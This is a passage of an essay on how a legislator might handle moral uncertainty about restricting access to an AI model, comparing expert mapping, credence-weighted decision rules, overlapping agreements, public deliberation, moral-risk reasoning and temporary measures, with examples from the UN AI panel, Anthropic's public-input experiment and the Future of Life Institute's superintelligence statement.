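| **Blocking a sale harms the buyer** | Oppose it unless the danger is extreme | Many existing export controls need a much stronger defence |
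| **A state may put its own citizens first** | Support it if it makes Americans safer | Other states may keep medicines from Americans in a shortage |

The last row might trouble a legislator who complained when other countries stopped exporting masks in 2020. She could give up the view, accept the implication, or look for a difference between masks and AI models. She would also end up with reasons that her constituents can follow, as Elster thinks a lawmaker should.

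Mintz-Woo thinks a lone philosopher on a commission should present a range of views, whereas one of several can reasonably argue for her own, because the others will answer her. The legislator can therefore let the critic and the defender each argue their case, but if she can consult only one of them, she should ask him to lay out the range of views.

Somebody has to decide which views go on the map. Mintz-Woo suggests including those that professional philosophers currently take seriously, and says that this is a practical choice that implies nothing about their truth. But readers are unlikely to choose a view they aren't shown. A philosopher who drew such a map in Aristotle's Athens might have left out the view that slavery is always wrong.

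The philosopher who draws the map also has to decide which implications to include. Mintz-Woo accepts that philosophers have biases, but thinks these affect their verdicts more than their ability to check arguments. That may be true of checking whether a conclusion follows, but deciding that the loss of a clinic belongs on the map and the loss of a data centre does not is a verdict about what matters. Mintz-Woo also offers his model to individuals forming moral beliefs, not to governments making policy. Even a legislator with a perfect map would still have to settle matters with colleagues who chose differently.

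### Mapmakers in climate science and at the UN

Scientists who advise governments have a similar model. *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that the economist Ottmar Edenhofer compares experts to cartographers, who show the possible routes, and politicians to navigators, who choose one. The UN climate panel's working group on cutting emissions has put at least parts of the model into practice.

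Maps of climate policy options can also leave options out. *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation* (2021) examines how the climate panel came to rely on large computer models of the economy and the climate to project routes to a temperature target. Most of the resulting routes to low warming assume that people will remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and hardly any let rich economies shrink. A politician willing to accept a smaller economy to limit warming would have trouble finding a route that reflects her view.

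The UN has tried to build the same division of labour for AI. In August 2025 it created a 40-member scientific panel through the General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution requires an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excludes military uses of AI. It also lists the ethical implications of AI among the topics for a separate annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. So the scientists report on the evidence, and mostly other people discuss what to do about it.

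The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, and parts of it describe the legislator's problem well. The panel (2026) notes that developers in poorer countries have adapted models that anyone can download to predict crop yields and read medical images. It also notes that nobody can withdraw such a model after its release. A reader could use both facts to argue for or against restrictions.

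Elsewhere the report comes closer to giving advice. It says that "a balanced approach" to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary commitments, and it calls a UN-based forum for governments and developers "one promising option", although the panel is itself a UN body. It also recommends balancing open innovation against safety standards. Anyone who thinks some claims of justice are too strict to be weighed against other goals would disagree. These recommendations are mild, and most governments could probably accept them, but they show that a report can be more or less prescriptive even when its authors have promised not to prescribe.

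People around the panel went further. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, called the risks "too high", which is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. According to UN News (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that what people did with the science was up to all of them. He then told governments "do not wait", though a government could accept every finding in the report and still think it wiser to wait.

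The panel has good reason to hold back, because governments with different values all have to use its work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility and political legitimacy. The panel's November 2026 brief on building AI capacity seems closer to Edenhofer's ideal. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises it as offering several routes, which countries can choose between according to their own needs, resources and priorities.

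### Weighing moral views by credence

Once the legislator has a map of the moral views, she could try an epistemic solution. She gives each view a credence, meaning her degree of confidence that it is true. She then multiplies each credence by how good or bad the bill would be if that view were true, and adds up the results. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and Robinson describes it as the most popular rule for decisions under moral uncertainty.

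Suppose the bill is worth +10 on the defender's view and −30 on the critic's, with no restriction counting as 0. If p is her credence in the defender's view, the bill's expected value is:

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

This is above zero only when p is greater than 75%. A legislator who is 60% confident in the defender should therefore vote against him as a hedge, much as people buy fire insurance for a house that probably won't burn down.

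The method is more useful when there are other options. The legislator might add an appeals process and compensation to the bill, or simply let in half of the firms it would have shut out. With invented scores for each version, and 50% credence in each view, the results are:

| Option | Defender's view | Critic's view | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full restriction** | +10 | −30 | −10 |
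| **Restriction with appeals and compensation** | +6 | −5 | +0.5 |
| **Restriction that lets in half the firms** | +2 | −15 | −6.5 |
| **No restriction** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The version with appeals is best if credence in the defender's view is between about 45% and 86%. Letting in half the firms is never best, because neither side rates that compromise highly.

The credences are the weak point, because the legislator has to set them by her own uncalibrated judgement. But she may not need a precise figure. If her confidence in the defender is anywhere between 50% and 80%, she should choose the version with appeals.

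The −30 is harder to explain. The critic can say that the bill is worse than doing nothing, and perhaps that it is six times as bad as the version with appeals. But his view doesn't determine how his units convert into the defender's, and the answer depends heavily on the conversion. To support the full restriction over none, the legislator needs 50% credence in the defender if the injustice scores −10, but 90% if it scores −90.

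In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose putting moral theories on a common scale by giving each theory's scores the same variance, roughly their spread across the options. This assumes that equally much is at stake under every theory. When there are only two options, the threshold is always 50%, whether the critic considers the bill a mild unfairness or a terrible wrong. That may be a fair way to weigh the theories, but a legislator who believes that grave wrongs should count for more has to reject it.

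Some views don't fit on any such scale. A critic who thinks claims of justice are too strict to weigh won't accept −30 or any other finite number. If the legislator scores the wrong as infinitely bad, even a 1% credence in the critic's view outweighs everything else. Finite numbers can also let a view she almost entirely rejects decide her vote. Suppose she is 99% confident in the critic and 1% confident in a view on which protecting future generations makes the bill worth +10,000. The bill's expected value is then 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 30, or about +70, which favors voting for it.

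Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. This makes it harder for an extreme view with one seat to control the result. But the legislator still has to assign the seats, and different bargaining rules can produce different laws.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People who will never agree on how likely each moral view is to be right may still agree on a law. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. For instance, people may vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, because they want to keep ecosystems stable, or because a rare plant might contain a useful drug.

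Congress gave the commission that wrote the Belmont Report eleven members, of whom no more than five could be researchers who experimented on people. They had to make recommendations about research on fetuses, children and prisoners, on which Americans disagreed bitterly. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, reported that its members largely agreed about particular kinds of cases but gave different reasons for their conclusions. If they had tried to agree on a moral theory first, they might never have got as far as making recommendations about prisoners.

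Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea to the split in AI policy between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about much more powerful future systems. They think such groups can set their disagreement aside when it is unlikely to end soon and they urgently need to act on something. For example, both groups might support rules on publishing research that other people could misuse, one because it worries about criminals who exploit vulnerable people, and the other because it worries about the eventual release of very advanced AI.

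The critic and the defender could try the same with the bill. They might both support a rule that gives the model to anyone who meets a published security standard, and gives everyone else written reasons for the refusal and a chance to appeal. The defender would accept it because it keeps the model away from attackers, and the critic because it no longer excludes people merely for being small or foreign.

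The agreement could break down as soon as someone sets the standard. If it costs $10 million to meet, hardly any small firms will qualify, and the critic will feel cheated. If it costs $10,000, the defender may think it useless. Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, and that groups may agree only on vague phrases such as "responsible AI development". They add that an early agreement can cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy, and that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some would dispute.

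A more serious danger arises when the people harmed by an agreement have no part in making it. In 1787 the men who wrote the US Constitution agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808. Some of them hated slavery and some profited from it, and each side had reasons to accept the deal, but the people shipped as slaves had no say in it. An agreement between American security officials and American companies about who may use AI could also be very stable and very unfair to people in Jakarta. Someone has to make a moral judgement about whose agreement matters before the negotiations begin.

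### Asking the public

Democratic procedures offer another kind of political solution. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe why this is attractive. If governments or developers could prove that their moral rules were correct, they would be justified in imposing them. Since they can't, there is a "justificatory gap", which giving the people affected a say might fill. A fair vote could make it legitimate to enforce a rule without showing that the rule is right.

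A public vote on the bill would ask people about facts and values at once. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually try to separate the two. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) says that assemblies mostly take on normative or political questions, but that nobody can completely separate these from technical ones. The organisers choose people at random, teach them about the subject and let them question experts. For the bill, a hundred citizens could hear the misuse adviser explain his 10% and then discuss how large a risk would justify shutting out people who had done nothing wrong.

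Anthropic tried a quicker form of public input in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They fell into two groups, but the groups agreed on most statements. The public's final list of principles shared roughly half its content with the list Anthropic's staff had written, and put more emphasis on impartiality. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's list.

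The exercise showed that a developer can put the public's principles into a model. But the two groups split over whether a chatbot should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and the organisers left such statements out because they lacked support from both groups. The bill raises the same kind of conflict, and Congress can't leave it out. The organisers also had to decide which statements to remove as duplicates or irrelevant, and how much agreement was enough. The participants voted on short statements without the weeks of learning and discussion an assembly would provide.

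In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), the policy scholar John P. Nelson suggests starting from what people already agree on. He borrows the idea of public values from Barry Bozeman, who surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens. Over 90% supported values including freedom of speech, freedom of religion, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy, economic opportunity and access to health care. Nelson thinks these values are a better foundation for AI policy than an opinion poll because they change more slowly than opinions about particular technologies.

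Public values identified in a survey have more political authority than a list of principles that experts wrote for one another, but neither settles whether a legislator should put physical safety or economic opportunity first when the two conflict. Nelson accepts that people disagree about how to apply public values, and hopes they will find common ground through discussion and experiments by individual states. A state can experiment more easily with rules for AI in hiring than with restrictions on AI capabilities, because an attacker can still use a model that is legal in a neighboring state.

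Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone, and they mention ways to combine them. For example, people could say which considerations matter to them, and experts could add any they had missed. In the case of the bill, the citizens could then weigh them. This would work well if the ethicists only added considerations, but if they could also remove some, they would be deciding part of the moral question themselves.

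Somebody also has to choose who counts as the public. An assembly of Americans can make a restriction more legitimate in America, but it can't speak for the foreign researchers who would lose access. Organisers could include people from other countries, as the Global Assembly did in 2021 when 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed climate change. The organisers would then have to decide how many seats to give the countries that would lose access and how many to give the likely targets of an attack.

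### Choosing by moral risk

Robinson doesn't think that either political or epistemic solutions are always better. She gives the example of a seat belt law that some people think would save lives and others think would violate their freedom. A government could look for a compromise, perhaps a small fine. But people might also disagree about whether to compromise or to look for the right answer, and then about how to settle that disagreement. Eventually someone has to use a method that not everyone accepts and that nobody is certain is right.

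Since there is no neutral place to start, Robinson proposes choosing the starting point with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how much would be lost. That risk depends heavily on the quality of the information. She thinks inferring people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and looking for a compromise could be much riskier than consulting moral philosophers about the right to healthcare. With better information about what people want, the compromise might be safer.

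This gives the legislator a reason to treat different parts of the bill differently. A compromise about how American companies should share the cost of security checks seems fairly safe, because all the companies can lobby and Congress could later repay any that were charged too much. A compromise about who may use the model is riskier, because the people with the most to lose are abroad and Congress may hear little from them. She might therefore give more weight to the moral arguments on their behalf, even if few of her colleagues find those arguments persuasive.

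But the legislator needs moral judgement to compare the risks. If the critic is right, the greatest risk is that Congress will bargain away foreigners' rights. The defender would say the greatest risk is that philosophical doubts will delay a law that could prevent thousands of deaths. Robinson admits that her proposal doesn't clearly favour any method and leaves open how to weigh these risks. The proposal seems most useful when one choice is risky on nearly every view, since the legislator can then avoid that choice without knowing which view is true.

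### Time limits and reversible measures

Many people would respond to this much uncertainty with a temporary measure. Congress could restrict the model for two years and let the law expire unless members vote to renew it, so that a mistaken restriction would not last long.

A time limit doesn't by itself change which choice is better. Suppose a two-year restriction does a fifth as much good as a ten-year one on the defender's view, and a fifth as much harm on the critic's. The scores shrink from +10 and −30 to +2 and −6, so the legislator still needs to be more than 75% confident in the defender's view to support the restriction. A shorter restriction is easier to justify only if most of the benefit comes early, or if Congress will learn something in the meantime and act on it.

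Congress could learn many facts in two years, such as whether attackers switched to other models and how many small firms closed. It is less clear that anyone would learn whether blocking a sale counts as harming the buyer. Still, foreign researchers might raise complaints with Congress that nobody had thought of, and these could change some members' moral views as well as their forecasts.

Waiting for facts is risky too, because of what the UN panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments can act now on poor evidence, or wait for good evidence that may arrive too late. The dilemma is worst for models that anyone can download, since nobody can withdraw them later.

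This is a good argument for caution before an open release, but delay can also have permanent effects. A firm that goes bankrupt during a two-year restriction doesn't come back when the law expires. Waiting also prolongs what one side objects to, whether that is a restriction they believe wrongs them or the lack of one when they fear an attack, so it isn't neutral, though people often think it is because it leaves things as they are.

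Temporary laws also tend to outlast their expiration dates. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. By contrast, Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. A legislator who votes for a temporary restriction should therefore ask who will want to renew it. The large companies that keep their access are an obvious possibility.

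Instead of restricting the model, the government could make access reversible. If small firms use the model only through the developer's own servers, they get most of the benefits, and the public keeps some protection because the developer can cut off anyone who misuses it. But people who object to depending on another country's permission would object to this control, so even the most cautious-looking option requires the legislator to decide how much that dependence matters.

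### The Statement on Superintelligence

A public statement from October 2025 treats the factual and moral questions separately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. Under the proposal, the prohibition would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

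The scientists' condition is mainly about whether people could keep control of such a system, which is an empirically hard question. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and researchers can at least test their methods on weaker systems. The public's condition is about whether to build the system at all. A scientist who can prove that a system is controllable has no special standing to decide whether everyone else should have to live with it. The statement doesn't require a consensus among ethicists, which seems sensible when nobody can check whether they are right. In Robinson's terms, it uses an epistemic solution for control and a political one for consent.

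The separation between scientific and public judgement isn't complete, because calling a system safe also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. It would be clearer to ask scientists how likely harm is and the public how much risk is acceptable. Public support also isn't evidence that a decision is just, and the statement doesn't specify which public has to give it.

The signatories themselves had an incompletely theorised agreement. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who presumably don't share a moral theory. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa. He can consistently help to set out the options as a panel member and argue for one as a private citizen, as long as readers can tell which he is doing.

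The prohibition would last until both conditions were met rather than expire on a set date, so people who wanted to build superintelligence would have to make their case first. Someone who expected superintelligence to cure most diseases might want the opposite default, with development going ahead unless scientists agreed that it was dangerous and the public objected. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute's default therefore has considerable support in the US, but the pollsters didn't survey people in the other countries it would affect.
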